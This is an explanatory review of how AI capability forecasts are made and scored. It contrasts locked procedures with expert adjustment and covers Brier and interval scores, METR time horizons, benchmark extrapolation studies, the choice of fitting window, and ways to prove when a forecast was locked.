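# Fixed forecasting procedures and expert adjustment in forecasts of AI capabilities and risks

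## Fixed procedures, expert adjustment and how forecasts are scored

An AI forecast is a prediction of what AI systems will be able to do, or what harm they will have caused, by some date. Some forecasters fit a curve to past measurements and extend it. Others ask experts for a date or a probability. Many combine the two by extending the curve and then using expert judgment to adjust the result.

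Suppose a team has to publish one date for when AI will reach some capability. Its trend line reaches the threshold in 2028. Its most experienced researcher has seen the same chart but expects 2031, because she thinks good training data will run short, which the chart doesn't account for. Should the team publish 2028 or 2031?

Dates in the literature differ by far more than three years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review drafted mostly by language models and checked by researchers, reports both trend extrapolations and expert forecasts. From 2019 to 2025, the length of software task that AI agents could finish doubled about every seven months. If that trend continues, agents will be able to finish week-long projects in the late 2020s, or around the turn of 2027 if a faster, more recent pace persists. In a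 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast gave even odds that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. Much of this gap comes from the forecasts' targets rather than their methods, since finishing a week-long programming project requires far less than outperforming humans at every task. The same survey's median date for full automation of labour was 2116. The accuracy of trend extrapolation and expert judgement can't be compared until both forecast the same thing.

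### What forecasters predict

Forecasters most often predict benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. MMLU, for example, is an exam across 57 subjects. The best AI systems scored about 44% on it in 2020 and over 86% by 2024. Human experts score around 90%, so there is little further improvement on MMLU to forecast.

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, treats a benchmark score as the joint product of the AI system, the version of the benchmark, the prompting or agent set-up, the computing budget at test time, the judge that marks the answers and the date. A different budget, for example, can change the score even when the system stays the same. "The best score on benchmark X by June" is therefore an incomplete forecasting target.

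The time horizon, a measure from the Berkeley non-profit METR, converts results into working time. METR has 228 software tasks. Engineers attempt most of them against the clock, typically about four attempts per task, and the geometric mean of the successful times becomes the length of the task. AI systems then try the same tasks repeatedly. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give the exact definition. Let $p(t)$ be the probability that a given AI system completes a task that takes people time $t$. Its time horizon at success rate $q$ is the $t$ at which $p(t) = q$. METR's original estimate fits a logistic curve to each system's results:

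$$\log\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

The left side is zero when $p = 0.5$, so the 50% horizon is $2^{\alpha/\beta}$. For 80% the left side is $\log 4$, so the horizon is shorter by a factor of $2^{(\log 4)/\beta}$. GPT-4's 50% horizon is 4 minutes, which is the time people need for the task. The calculation uses neither the time GPT-4 takes nor release dates. The well-known exponential trend appears only when the horizons are plotted against release dates.

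A composite index combines many benchmarks into one number. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI. Nguyen and Fithian point out that it can combine many benchmarks because it does not tie capability to an outside unit such as human time. As a result, a point on the index means little by itself.

Forecasts also cover dated milestones, such as the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) under some definition, and risk events, such as a serious cyberattack carried out by an AI system. Policymakers care most about these forecasts, which are also the hardest to check. Sarma and colleagues observe that AGI has not arrived, so nobody has a track record in predicting it, and skill on short, well-specified questions may not carry over.

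### From pure judgment to a locked procedure

In a locked procedure, the forecaster fixes and timestamps the data rules, model and update rules before the outcomes are known, then runs the procedure without manual changes. An expert adjustment is a change that a person makes to a procedure's output based on their judgment of the particular case. Forecasting practice ranges from unaided personal opinion to fully locked procedures.

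At the judgment end, a forecaster just names a number. The survey median of 2047 aggregates such numbers. Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting*, describe rules of thumb that people seem to use to forecast from a chart, such as starting from the last data point of a rising series and adjusting it upwards.

In a partly fixed procedure, a person chooses the inputs and a model calculates the result. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report *Biological Anchors* estimated when enough computing power would be available to reach a threshold based mostly on the human brain. Its median estimate was about 2050. Sarma and colleagues note that estimates of the brain's computation differ by orders of magnitude and that modest changes to them can shift the date by decades. The forecast therefore depends in good part on which brain estimate the forecaster chooses.

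Further along the range, a model produces a forecast and a person then changes it. The researcher with the 2031 forecast does this, as do sales managers who correct a computer's demand forecast and doctors who overrule a formula for how a patient will fare. The person may know something that the data do not contain. The danger is that the data already reflect it, a problem Petropoulos and colleagues call double counting. If a shortage of training data has been slowing progress for a year, the trend line already reflects the slowdown, and a researcher who adjusts for the shortage subtracts it twice. At the far end of the range, forecasters issue the procedure's forecast unchanged.

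A forecaster can still influence a forecast without adjusting its output. The written rules can leave room for discretion in four places: the data, the form of the model, the inputs and the output.

Before a procedure can run, someone has to decide which AI systems to count, which benchmark version to use and which year to start the series. The starting year alone can change the forecast a great deal, as the two dates for week-long projects show. The data can also contain expert judgment that few readers will look for. According to Nguyen and Fithian, nobody could obtain valid timings from engineers for 29% of METR's tasks, so an expert's estimate is used instead. A procedure that uses these figures therefore relies partly on expert estimates, even if nobody intervenes while it runs.

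The form of the model is the equation it uses. METR's logistic curve assumes that a task's difficulty for AI systems rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. Nguyen and Fithian refitted the same data with a flexible curve and found it nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. On their reading, a jump from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. Their model also predicts held-out results better. A forecaster who extends time horizons by a fixed multiple per year adopts METR's assumption, perhaps without noticing.

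Inputs are the quantities that drive the model, together with any values assumed for them. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, used only release date as their input, because developers no longer publish training compute for most leading systems. They used the date to predict a system's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena (a public site where users compare answers), then used the rating to predict its benchmark score. This method had come second in their backtests, which fit a method to earlier data and score it on later data that the testers already have, but they chose it because the data were available. The choice seems sensible, and dates have the further advantage that future ones are known, whereas future training compute must itself be forecast.

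Most people picture expert adjustment as a change to the output, such as moving the date or widening the interval. Dropping a forecast that looks silly, without reporting it, is also an adjustment to the output, and readers then see only the forecasts that somebody found plausible.

"No manual intervention" means that, after the lock, the written rules determine every choice in the four places. People still wrote those rules, which reflect their judgment throughout. The procedure may also take in new data and refit every month, as long as the rules state when and how.

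A study that fixes its procedure in advance also needs evidence of when it did so. *Large Language Models for Forecasting of Electricity Price Spikes* (2026) froze its protocol on 13 October 2026, before any forecasting model was fitted. The researchers then made 44 dated amendments, many of them in response to development results, and froze the protocol again five days later. They published hashes, short codes that change if a file is altered. These can show that a file has stayed the same but not when it was frozen, and no third party had timestamped them. All the price spikes in the test period had already happened before the first freeze. The researchers openly disclose all of this, but their assurance that nobody had looked at the test data rests on their own records. A prospective test, on outcomes that nobody could yet know, would have made that assurance unnecessary.

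### Calibration, sharpness and the Brier score

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. About 70% of the events that a forecaster puts at 70% should happen. For forecasts given as ranges, the equivalent check is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated intervals. A set of 80% intervals should contain about 80% of outcomes.

If 30% of AI systems have passed some test in the past, a forecaster can say 30% for every new one and be well calibrated without indicating which will pass. So forecasters also want sharpness, which means forecasts as narrow or as decisive as possible. Sharpness alone is not enough, because a forecast that puts all its weight on one value is perfectly sharp but will usually be wrong. *Simple Macroeconomic Forecast Distributions for the G7 Economies* (2024) therefore follows a rule from the statistician Tilmann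 Gneiting and his co-authors, which is to maximise sharpness subject to calibration.

Proper scoring rules combine the two qualities in a single number. In the definition that *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) uses, a rule is proper if forecasters can expect their best score by stating what they actually believe. The Brier score is the standard one for yes-or-no events. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. (Some authors, Petropoulos and colleagues among them, put a minus sign in front, so that higher is better.)

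Suppose a locked procedure gives 0.7 for the event that some AI system passes a test by December, and an expert raises this to 0.9. Suppose also that 0.7 is right. The procedure's expected score is

$$0.7 \times (1-0.7)^2 + 0.3 \times (0-0.7)^2 = 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21$$

and the expert's is

$$0.7 \times (1-0.9)^2 + 0.3 \times (0-0.9)^2 = 0.007 + 0.243 = 0.25.$$

The adjustment has made the expected Brier score worse by 0.04. If the true probability is $p$ and the forecaster states $q$, the expected score is $p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$. The first term comes from chance, which no forecaster can remove, and the second is the penalty for stating $q$ instead of $p$, here $0.2^2$. If the true probability had been 0.9, the adjustment would have improved the expected score by the same amount, and at 0.8 it would have made no difference.

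In this example, the expert's adjustment makes the score worse on average but better in most cases. The event happens seven times in ten, and each time the expert scores better than the procedure, 0.01 against 0.09. In the other three cases she scores worse, 0.81 against 0.49. A manager who reviews one forecast at a time will therefore usually conclude that she was right to adjust it.

The choice of score also matters. A linear score, which awards the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened, is not proper, because someone who believes 0.7 maximises her expected award by claiming certainty. The logarithmic score is proper but penalises overconfidence much more heavily than the Brier score. If an event does not happen, moving the forecast from 0.9 to 0.99 raises the Brier score only from 0.81 to 0.98, but doubles the logarithmic penalty from 2.3 to 4.6. Picking the score after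 seeing the outcomes gives a team another way to exercise discretion.

### Scoring intervals, and how little ten forecasts prove

For a quantity such as a benchmark score or a time horizon, forecasters usually state an interval from $\ell$ to $u$ that should contain the outcome $y$ with probability $1-\alpha$. The interval score for one such forecast is

$$IS_\alpha = (u-\ell) + \frac{2}{\alpha}(\ell-y)\,\mathbf{1}\{y<\ell\} + \frac{2}{\alpha}(y-u)\,\mathbf{1}\{y>u\}$$

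where $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Lower is better again. The forecaster pays for the width of the interval, and pays extra for a miss in proportion to its size. An 80% interval has $\alpha = 0.2$, so each point of a miss costs ten.

Suppose a procedure forecasts a range of 50 to 90 for next year's best score on a benchmark, and an expert who finds this uselessly vague narrows it to 60 to 80. If the result is 72, each forecast is scored by the width of its range, so she scores 20 and the procedure scores 40. If the result is 85, the procedure still scores 40, but she scores 70, which is 20 for the width plus 50 for missing by five points.

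Epidemiologists often score several intervals at once. *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* (2026), for example, combines scores for intervals at eleven levels with the error of the median. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, show that this combined score, called the weighted interval score, splits into a part for sharpness and separate penalties for predicting too high and too low. The split is useful for judging adjustments, because an expert who always adjusts upwards will accumulate penalties for predicting too high.

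Coverage is easier to explain than any of these scores, and easier to over-read. Suppose six of ten outcomes fall inside a forecaster's 80% intervals. That looks like overconfidence. But if her intervals really do catch 80% of outcomes, and the ten are independent, the chance of six or fewer hits is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{6}\binom{10}{k}\,0.8^k\,0.2^{10-k} \approx 0.12.$$

If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives ten 80% intervals, six or fewer will contain the outcome about one time in eight. A forecaster whose 80% intervals catch only 60% of outcomes in the long run will still get eight or more out of ten about 17% of the time, and so appear well calibrated. Ten forecasts are therefore weak evidence, and a fair comparison between an expert and a procedure needs many more. AI outcomes are also rarely independent, since one strong release can change the results on a dozen benchmarks together.

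In August 2026, *Meta Models* (2026) forecast the loss (the error that training reduces) of a large public training run, and the forecast was committed to version control about five hours before the next reading. All 14 later readings fell inside the forecast's 90% intervals. Even if the readings were independent, a calibrated forecaster would get this result about 23% of the time, and one whose intervals were far too wide would get it nearly always. The readings all came from a single run, so they provide much less evidence than 14 separate tests would. The forecast's average error was well under half that of the scaling law the run's developers had fitted, which is better evidence of skill than the coverage. The run then crashed about 15% of the way through, and the forecast of its final loss remains untested.

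## Writing a forecasting procedure and locking it

A good test of a locked procedure is whether two people who follow it on the same day, without consulting its author, would publish the same number. Few AI forecasts would pass. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, a 2025 study that predicts benchmark scores from release dates, comes closer than most because Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues published their equations, data and code. They did not present it as a locked procedure, but it shows how many choices remain after a team has written down its equations.

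### The target and the data

The document starts with the target and the source that will be used to score it. One of the study's targets is the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs for AI agents to fix. The abstract gives a forecast of 87% by the beginning of 2026 for the best agent set-ups, while the list of contributions gives 85% by early 2026. The gap is small, but scoring the forecast requires one number and one date. A target precise enough to lock might read "the highest score on the official SWE-bench Verified leaderboard at noon UTC on 31 January 2026".

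The document also needs a rule for when the source publishes no report in the scoring window. *CERES* (Pedersen, 2026) describes an automated system that forecasts food crises in 43 countries. Pedersen scores its forecasts against the IPC, an international classification of food insecurity. The outcome is 1 if the IPC reports a crisis within 30 days of the target date and 0 otherwise. But the IPC typically publishes only every three to six months for each country. Taken literally, the rule records a 0 for a country in crisis whenever no report comes out in the window.

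AI forecasts can have the same problem. METR publishes its time horizons in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* and warns there that it may measure a new system late or not at all. A forecast of "METR's highest published horizon in December" could therefore be wrong because METR was short of staff. If a measurement is late or missing, the forecaster can extend the deadline, use a second source or void the question, as long as the document already says which.

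The forecaster should also set a cut-off date for the data and save a copy, because public databases change after that date. Chatbot Arena ratings, for example, depend on which other systems are in the pool. Pimpale and colleagues list a single rating for each system, so their backtest appears to use ratings that reflect votes cast after the simulated forecast dates.

A change in how the data are collected can also be a sensible cut-off. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, builds a price index for AI services from archived price pages. The main index ends in July 2026 because Zhu had only live pages for August, and these included many listings that the archive had never captured. Of the 3,208 AI models with prices, 462 appear only in August.

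Then the document has to state which AI systems count. Pimpale and colleagues forecast the frontier, meaning the best performance available at a given time. With $x$ for the release date and $y$ for the score, system $i$ is on the frontier if no system $j$ has both

$$x_j < x_i \quad \text{and} \quad y_j > y_i.$$

In other words, nothing released earlier scored higher. A computer can apply this rule on its own, but someone has to supply the release dates. The study's agent data list a release date of 6 November 2023 for a version of GPT-4 Turbo whose name contains the date 9 April 2024. They list March 2022 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, eight months before ChatGPT came out. Both release dates seem to belong to earlier versions of the same models.

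Seven systems in that data set are on the frontier when $y$ is the Elo rating, and an ordinary least-squares line through them rises by about 77 Elo points a year. If GPT-3.5 Turbo's release date were one year later and nothing else changed, the line would rise by about 115 points a year. A locked procedure should therefore define "release date", for instance as the day the public could first use the exact version that was tested.

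### The curve

The simplest method in the study goes straight from an input $x$, either the release date or the logarithm of training compute, to a benchmark score $y$:

$$y = \sigma(ax + b), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that climbs from near 0 and flattens out near 1. It suits benchmark scores because they can't exceed 100%.

The two-step methods go through a measure of general capability, $z$:

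$$z = cx + d, \qquad y = \sigma(ez + f).$$

The researchers tried the Elo rating and PC-1 for $z$. PC-1 is the first principal component of a table of benchmark scores, which is the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation between systems. In earlier work by others, it accounted for about 80% of that variation. The researchers fit the straight line only to frontier systems. They fit the sigmoid to all systems, assuming that general capability translates into benchmark scores in the same way for weak and strong systems.

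Substituting the line into the sigmoid gives $y = \sigma(ecx + ed + f)$, which is again a sigmoid in $x$, so the one-step and two-step methods forecast curves of the same shape. The one-step method estimates the slope from only a handful of frontier scores, whereas the two-step method can also use data from systems behind the frontier.

To forecast when a benchmark will reach some score $q$, the forecaster solves for the date:

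$$x_q = \frac{\log\frac{q}{1-q} - f - ed}{ec}.$$

Two assumptions in these equations are worth stating in the document. The first is the ceiling, or maximum score. The researchers set it at 1 for every benchmark except RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks on which 1 is the level of a human expert. For RE-Bench they used 1.67, the average of its designers' estimates of the best achievable performance. An expert-level score is then 60% of the maximum, on the steep part of the curve. With a ceiling of 1.1, it would be on the flat part, and the forecast date would probably be much later.

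The other is the straight line. It treats a gain of 50 Elo points as the same amount of progress anywhere on the scale, so the forecast depends on the scale's spacing as well as its ranking. Two scales can rank systems almost identically and still imply quite different trends, as Zhu found with a capability scale made from 64 benchmarks. Ten of the benchmarks link older systems to newer ones, and six of those ten showed signs that their questions had leaked into training data. Dropping the six hardly changed the ranking of AI models (the rank correlation was 0.998). But it cut the estimated annual fall in prices by 0.40 and 0.51 on the log scale under two of Zhu's three treatments of measurement error. Under the third, the cut was 0.17, with an interval that included zero. For comparison, Zhu's headline estimate of the fall is 0.51.

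### Testing the procedure before the lock

Before using any of their six methods on agents, Pimpale and colleagues backtested all six on 38 language models from a public leaderboard. They sorted the models by release date, split them into four groups of about equal size, and tested each method with an expanding window. They fitted the method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, then fitted it to the first three and predicted the fourth. This is better than holding out models at random, since a forecaster can't fit a curve to models that haven't been released yet.

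They repeated this for six benchmarks and scored only the frontier models in each test group. The error is the root mean squared error, on a scale where 1 is a perfect benchmark score:

| Step in between | From training compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Elo rating | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| PC-1 | 0.105 | 0.082 |

The method that goes from release date to PC-1 to benchmark had the lowest typical error, about 8 percentage points. The method the researchers chose, which uses Elo instead of PC-1, came second at 9.5 points. Nearly all leading systems have an Elo rating, but many lack some of the scores needed to calculate PC-1.

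The ranking is less reliable than three decimal places make it look. Using Elo as an intermediate step improves the forecasts from release dates but makes those from compute much worse, which is odd if Elo measures capability well. Each test group has so few frontier models that one or two unusual systems could explain this result, and the researchers expect these errors to be noisy.

In a separate test, they predicted the scores of all models, not just those on the frontier, directly from each measure. Release date did worst, with an error of 0.146, compared with 0.068 for PC-1 and 0.080 for Elo. That makes sense because developers release small, weak models every month, so release date is a poor guide to any one model's score. The best available model improves much more steadily. An input can work well for one target and poorly for another, so the backtest has to use the same target as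 the forecast.

The study's backtest falls short of that in two ways. Some of its test windows are only two months long, while the forecasts look ten months or more ahead. Its six benchmarks consist mostly of questions, while the forecasts concern agents that work through long tasks with tools. The researchers acknowledge the first problem and say they have little evidence about accuracy over longer periods.

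A team that wants to lock such a procedure could also lock its rule for choosing the method. For example, it could commit to using the method with the lowest backtest error among those whose inputs exist for at least 90% of frontier systems. This would turn the preference for Elo into a rule, and readers could check whether the team had followed it.

### What the interval covers

Pimpale and colleagues computed their intervals with a bootstrap. In a bootstrap, the forecaster draws a new data set from the old one at random, with replacement, so some systems appear more than once and others drop out. The forecaster then refits the curve and records the date when it reaches the target score. The researchers did this 10,000 times. For a score of 90% on SWE-bench Verified, their central estimate is March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. For expert level on RE-Bench,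 the estimate is December 2026, with an interval from August 2025 to May 2033.

Both intervals stretch much further into the future than towards the present. This is partly because the slope $ec$ is in the denominator of the formula for the date, so lowering the slope delays the date more than raising it by the same amount brings it forward. For example, a benchmark that still has to climb 2 units on the log-odds scale takes one year at 2 units a year, eight months at 3 units a year, and two years at 1 unit a year. A slightly flatter slope is enough to produce the long tail, and an expert should consider this before trimming the tail for looking silly.

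A bootstrap only resamples the systems already in the data, so it measures how much the forecast depends on which systems happened to be included. It doesn't account for the possibility that the S-curve is the wrong shape, that its ceiling is wrong, or that developers find a new way to train. The researchers warn that progress could be faster than they forecast because nearly all of their data predate systems trained to reason at length before answering.

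A forecast's interval may not cover the effect of elicitation, the effort spent on getting the best performance out of a model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the researchers' own simple agent, which had 50 messages and 2 million tokens for each task. The best public agent known to use the same model solved 62.2%. So the researchers made two forecasts, one from their own runs and one that added the public results. The first reaches 90% in January 2028, four months after the end of the 95% interval around the second.

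They also made smaller choices by judgement. They wrote a special prompt for SWE-bench Verified but kept the standard one for Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, because performance there seemed adequate. They set the target score at 90%, which they call arbitrary. These choices aren't improper, but a locked procedure would need a rule for each one before anyone saw the results.

How a forecaster labels an interval also matters. Pedersen gets intervals for the food-crisis forecasts by adding random noise to the inputs, and calls them sensitivity intervals because they have no guaranteed coverage. They are also too narrow, because Pedersen adds independent noise to the drought and vegetation measures, which have a correlation of about 0.70.

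The forecaster can instead set the interval's width from past errors. In split-conformal calibration, the forecaster sets some cases aside, measures how far the forecasts for them missed, and makes the interval wide enough to have contained the outcomes in, say, 90% of them. The width then accounts for every kind of error that occurred in those cases, including errors from a badly shaped curve. But this method needs errors from forecasts made equally far ahead. Using two-month errors to set the width of a ten-month forecast requires a further assumption about how errors grow.

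### The fitting window

The choice that moves an AI trend forecast most may be the year in which the data start. METR (2026) published doubling times for the 50% time horizon under three starting years. If the horizon doubles every $D$ days and starts at 12 hours, then a year later it is

$$H = 12 \times 2^{365/D} \text{ hours}.$$

| Data in the fit | Doubling time | Horizon after a year |
|---|---|---|
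| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | about 43 hours |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | about 83 hours |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | about 209 hours |

The 12-hour start is for illustration. It comes from a later revision of METR's estimates, and the highest horizon in the January 2026 release was 320 minutes. The forecasts range from about one working week to more than five, even though they use the same measurements and the same kind of curve.

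METR's confidence interval for the fit since 2023 is 107 to 161 days. Over a year this gives 58 to 128 hours, which excludes the forecasts from the other two windows. The interval reflects uncertainty about the slope within the chosen window, but not about which window to choose. METR gives no interval for the fit since 2024.

Any of the three is defensible. The long window has the most data, but METR had not re-estimated the systems from before 2023 on its new tasks, so that fit combines old measurements with new ones. The short window is closest to current conditions but has few points. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that METR's first estimate of a faster pace since 2024 used only six data points. The post still treats the faster pace as current, but predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of computing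 budgets. A procedure could include that slowdown, provided it states when the slowdown begins and how large it is.

In Zhu's price index, the choice of window changes even the direction of the estimated trend. Zhu estimates price changes within overlapping windows of several months and joins them into one series. For the quality-adjusted price of a completed task, 13-month windows give a fall of 0.48 a year on the log scale, or about 38%. Seven-month windows give a rise of 0.79, which more than doubles the price, and a single fit to all the months gives a rise of 0.31. In the November 2026 text, Zhu treats the 13-month window as the pre-specified one, so the headline number is a fall. A seven-month window could equally have been pre-specified, and the headline number would then have been a rise. All the intervals include zero, and Zhu rightly concludes that the data do not establish a decline.

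Prices per token, which Zhu could measure much better, show one reason trends can differ between time windows. After adjustment for quality, prices fell by 0.51 a year between January 2025 and July 2026. Half of the total change came in two months, February and September 2025, when strong new models entered the market. From January to July 2026, prices did not fall at all. If progress comes in steps, the slope of a short window depends heavily on whether it includes a step. AI benchmarks often move in steps too, since a few releases a year set most of the records.

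Locking a window prevents the forecaster from switching to a more convenient one later, but it doesn't make the window right. Lin, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Average Error Through Oracle-Informed Stress Tests for Time-Series Forecasting*, give a good idea of how often a choice that looks right before it is locked turns out wrong. They studied how 24 forecasting methods respond when the process behind the data changes, and picked out five patterns from the results. They fixed the direction and statistical test for each pattern, then generated three fresh batches of data. Only one pattern held up, and another went in the opposite direction in all three batches.

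If a forecaster can't justify one window over another, the document can specify several windows and fixed weights for averaging their results, or require the forecaster to publish all the results side by side. In METR's case, readers would then see 43, 83 and 209 hours together and learn more about the uncertainty than they would from any one of the intervals.

### Missing data, updates and stopping

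The leaderboard data of Pimpale and colleagues list 51 models. The researchers dropped 13 because nobody had published how much data they were trained on, which left the 38 in the backtest. The gaps are not random, since the 13 include all four models from the French company Mistral AI and several that other groups built on Mistral's. Dropping them was reasonable because it let the researchers compare all six methods on the same models. But the method they chose doesn't use the amount of training data, so a procedure that ran only that method could have kept the 13.

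Bad values are harder to handle than missing ones. In the same data, Qwen2.5-72B scores 1% on a set of hard mathematics problems, while the older Qwen2-72B scores 38%. The most likely explanation is a marking fault, perhaps an answer format that the marking program couldn't read. Deleting such values by eye would reintroduce the forecaster's discretion. A rule could instead require checking any score less than half its predecessor's against a second source, and keeping the score if no second source exists.

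Other forecasters have written rules for handling data problems. Zhu records 601 gaps in the price data and fills none of them. Pedersen's system stops the run if it fails to load or standardise the data. If fewer than three of the six inputs are available for a region, the system still publishes a forecast but flags it and widens the interval.

Filling gaps in the data can make a forecasting test unreliable. *Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines* (Nicolaysen, 2026) compared methods for forecasting the carbon intensity of electricity in nine Nordic zones. The study kept an older method for filling gaps, and used the filled values both as input and as the true values for scoring forecasts. In one zone, 54.5% of the hours in the final test period were filled. In another, the series was constant throughout, so nearly every method had an error of exactly zero.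 Nicolaysen had noticed the filling problem before running the new models, and had registered a second analysis of the six zones without filled hours.

An update schedule should specify when the procedure runs, what it refits and which of its forecasts count for scoring. A forecast that a team updates monthly will get more accurate as the deadline approaches, so a team that can choose which month's forecast is scored can look better by choosing a late one. Pedersen's system runs every Monday at 06:00 UTC, and each forecast has a 90-day horizon.

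When a quantity depends on data that don't exist yet at the lock, the document can fix a formula instead of a value. *Large Language Models for Forecasting of Electricity Price Spikes* had to assume how long after its creation a market notice becomes readable. The researchers committed to measuring the delays, taking the 99th percentile and rounding it up to the next five minutes, with a minimum of 15 minutes. This gave 25 minutes. The types of notice used in the study would have given 30, but the researchers kept 25 because the formula covered all notices. They reported that the locked choice was again slightly off.

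A procedure needs stopping rules that end or pause it if the leaderboard closes or scores get too close to the ceiling for the curve to be meaningful. A revised benchmark needs a separate rule because old and new scores may not be comparable. Other stopping rules prevent early conclusions. For example, Pedersen will not report a Brier score until 100 forecasts have come due, or a reliability diagram until 500 have.

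Nicolaysen calculated in advance that the smallest difference 14 days of forecasts could reliably detect was about 3 percentage points of error, and committed to calling anything smaller "not determined". All six differences were smaller, including four with p-values below 0.05 that might otherwise have been announced as wins.

Rehearsing the whole procedure on old or invented outcomes before locking it helps catch checks that can't be run or interpreted. An afternoon with made-up data would probably have exposed two such problems. Zhu registered a test for leaked questions in the ten linking benchmarks, but it could not be run on seven of them because those seven were older than nearly all the AI models in the data. Pedersen registered a check on how many outcomes fall inside the 90% intervals. But those intervals are ranges of probability, such as 0.85 to 0.95, and each outcome is a yes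 or a no, so it is unclear what "inside" would mean.

Even a rehearsed procedure will need changes, and the team should log each one with its date, reason and effect on the forecast. Nicolaysen's log has twelve entries, eight from before the registration and four from after it. In one entry, a standard statistical model rerun with the same code and data stopped after one iteration instead of the previous 22, and its average error changed from 2.466% to 2.460%. Nicolaysen ruled out the obvious causes but never found the real one. The difference is tiny, but rerunning the same code may not reproduce a forecast exactly, so a team should lock the forecasts themselves along with the code that made them.

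### Proving when the lock happened

Since a hash can't show when a forecaster froze a file, she needs a clock that she doesn't control to prove the date.

A forecaster can prove that the document existed by a certain date by uploading it to a public registry such as OSF Registries, which records the time of submission and keeps a copy, under embargo if necessary. A timestamping service can also prove the date, without anyone else seeing the document. OpenTimestamps, for instance, takes a hash of the document and anchors it in the Bitcoin blockchain, a public ledger that no single person can backdate. If the hash is anchored in a block from 2 November, the document existed by then.

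A code repository is weaker evidence because the dates on its entries come from the author's own computer and its owner can rewrite the history. Pushing the entries to a public site helps only if someone else has made a copy. Pedersen relies on a repository's history. Nicolaysen went further and combined a Bitcoin timestamp, a cryptographic signature (which shows who signed the file), a copy in the public archive Zenodo and a submission to OSF.

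All of these show that the document existed by a certain date, but not what its author had already seen or tried by then. Nicolaysen submitted the plan to OSF at 07:49 UTC on 2 November 2026, about 20 minutes after downloading the last of the data. The final test period had ended a few hours earlier, so every outcome already existed. As with the electricity price study, readers have to take the author's word, in this case that no new model had run before the timestamp. A daily log that started with the registration is better evidence, because the program timestamps each forecast before most of the hours it covers.

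A forecaster could also privately timestamp five procedures that contradict one another, wait, and reveal only the one that worked, with a genuine date. This is much harder if a registry lists all of a forecaster's submissions, or if the forecaster states publicly, when locking the procedure, that it is the only one for that target.

*TS-Arena* (2026) describes a platform that avoids most of these problems by enforcing the submission deadlines itself. It runs forecasting contests on electricity prices, demand and generation. In each round, participants receive the data up to the present and must submit their forecasts before the next value of the series exists. The platform rejects late submissions. For data that come every 15 minutes, participants have 14 minutes. The platform also keeps old versions of its data, so researchers can reconstruct what a participant could have known at the time,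 even if the grid operator later corrected the figures. So far it scores only single-value forecasts, so the results can't show whether anybody's prediction intervals are calibrated.

Forecasters of AI can copy an energy contest's closing time and data archive, but they may wait a year for a result, whereas the contest produces a new one every few minutes. A closing time also offers less protection in AI forecasting. No one knows the next electricity price until the market sets it, but a developer may know a new model's benchmark scores weeks before the public does. A forecaster with friends at the company could submit on time and already know the result. A locked AI forecasting procedure should therefore include a statement of whether anyone involved has access to unreleased results.

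### What a locked record looks like when parts of it fail

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) applied locks and blind tests to very small AI systems. It forecast when a language model acquires induction during training. Induction is the ability to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the same text. It arrives suddenly, but a component that retrieves information from the preceding word or symbol forms first. Howe trained 30 small models that differed only in their random starting point and found that this component crossed a set threshold about 975 training steps before induction appeared.

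This gave a simple rule that induction arrives 825 to 1,125 steps after the component crosses the threshold. Howe committed the rule to a public repository before training new models. Induction arrived within the forecast interval in all 10 runs with a wider model and less repetition in the training text, and in 9 of 10 runs with a different artificial language. Neither test produced a false alarm.

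Howe then tried to break the rule. Halving the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step, made the gap 2.27 times as long, and halving the number of examples per step made it 2.35 times as long. Forecasts based on a fixed gap of about 975 steps would have been badly wrong in both cases. The rule had passed two blind tests because the changes in those tests happened not to affect the pace of learning. Howe replaced it with a proportional rule, under which induction arrives at 1.11 to 1.36 times the step at which the component crosses the threshold. The new rule passed a third blind test, though that test included only five runs.

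Other parts failed as well. In a language designed so that the component would be useful for a different reason, the original alarm went off in all 10 runs in which induction could never develop. Requiring two signals at once fixed this. The registered measure of success, a rank correlation, was a poor choice, because a rule based on the training error achieved the same correlation of 0.977 with a median warning of only 50 steps, so it mostly detected the event as it happened. An early definition of the event, half of a run's own maximum score, failed twice because of outliers late in training, so Howe replaced it with an absolute threshold. Any target of the form "half of the best score so far" has the same weakness.

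The paper lists all of these failures in one table, including four times when results met a condition Howe had set in advance for abandoning an idea. The record covers only one ability in tiny models, and its dates rely on Howe's own repository, but it shows which rules Howe fixed before each test and which Howe added afterwards as repairs. Howe could measure how wide the intervals should be by training dozens of models. Forecasters of the largest AI systems will struggle to do the same, because a developer trains its largest model once.

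## How experts adjust forecasts of AI progress

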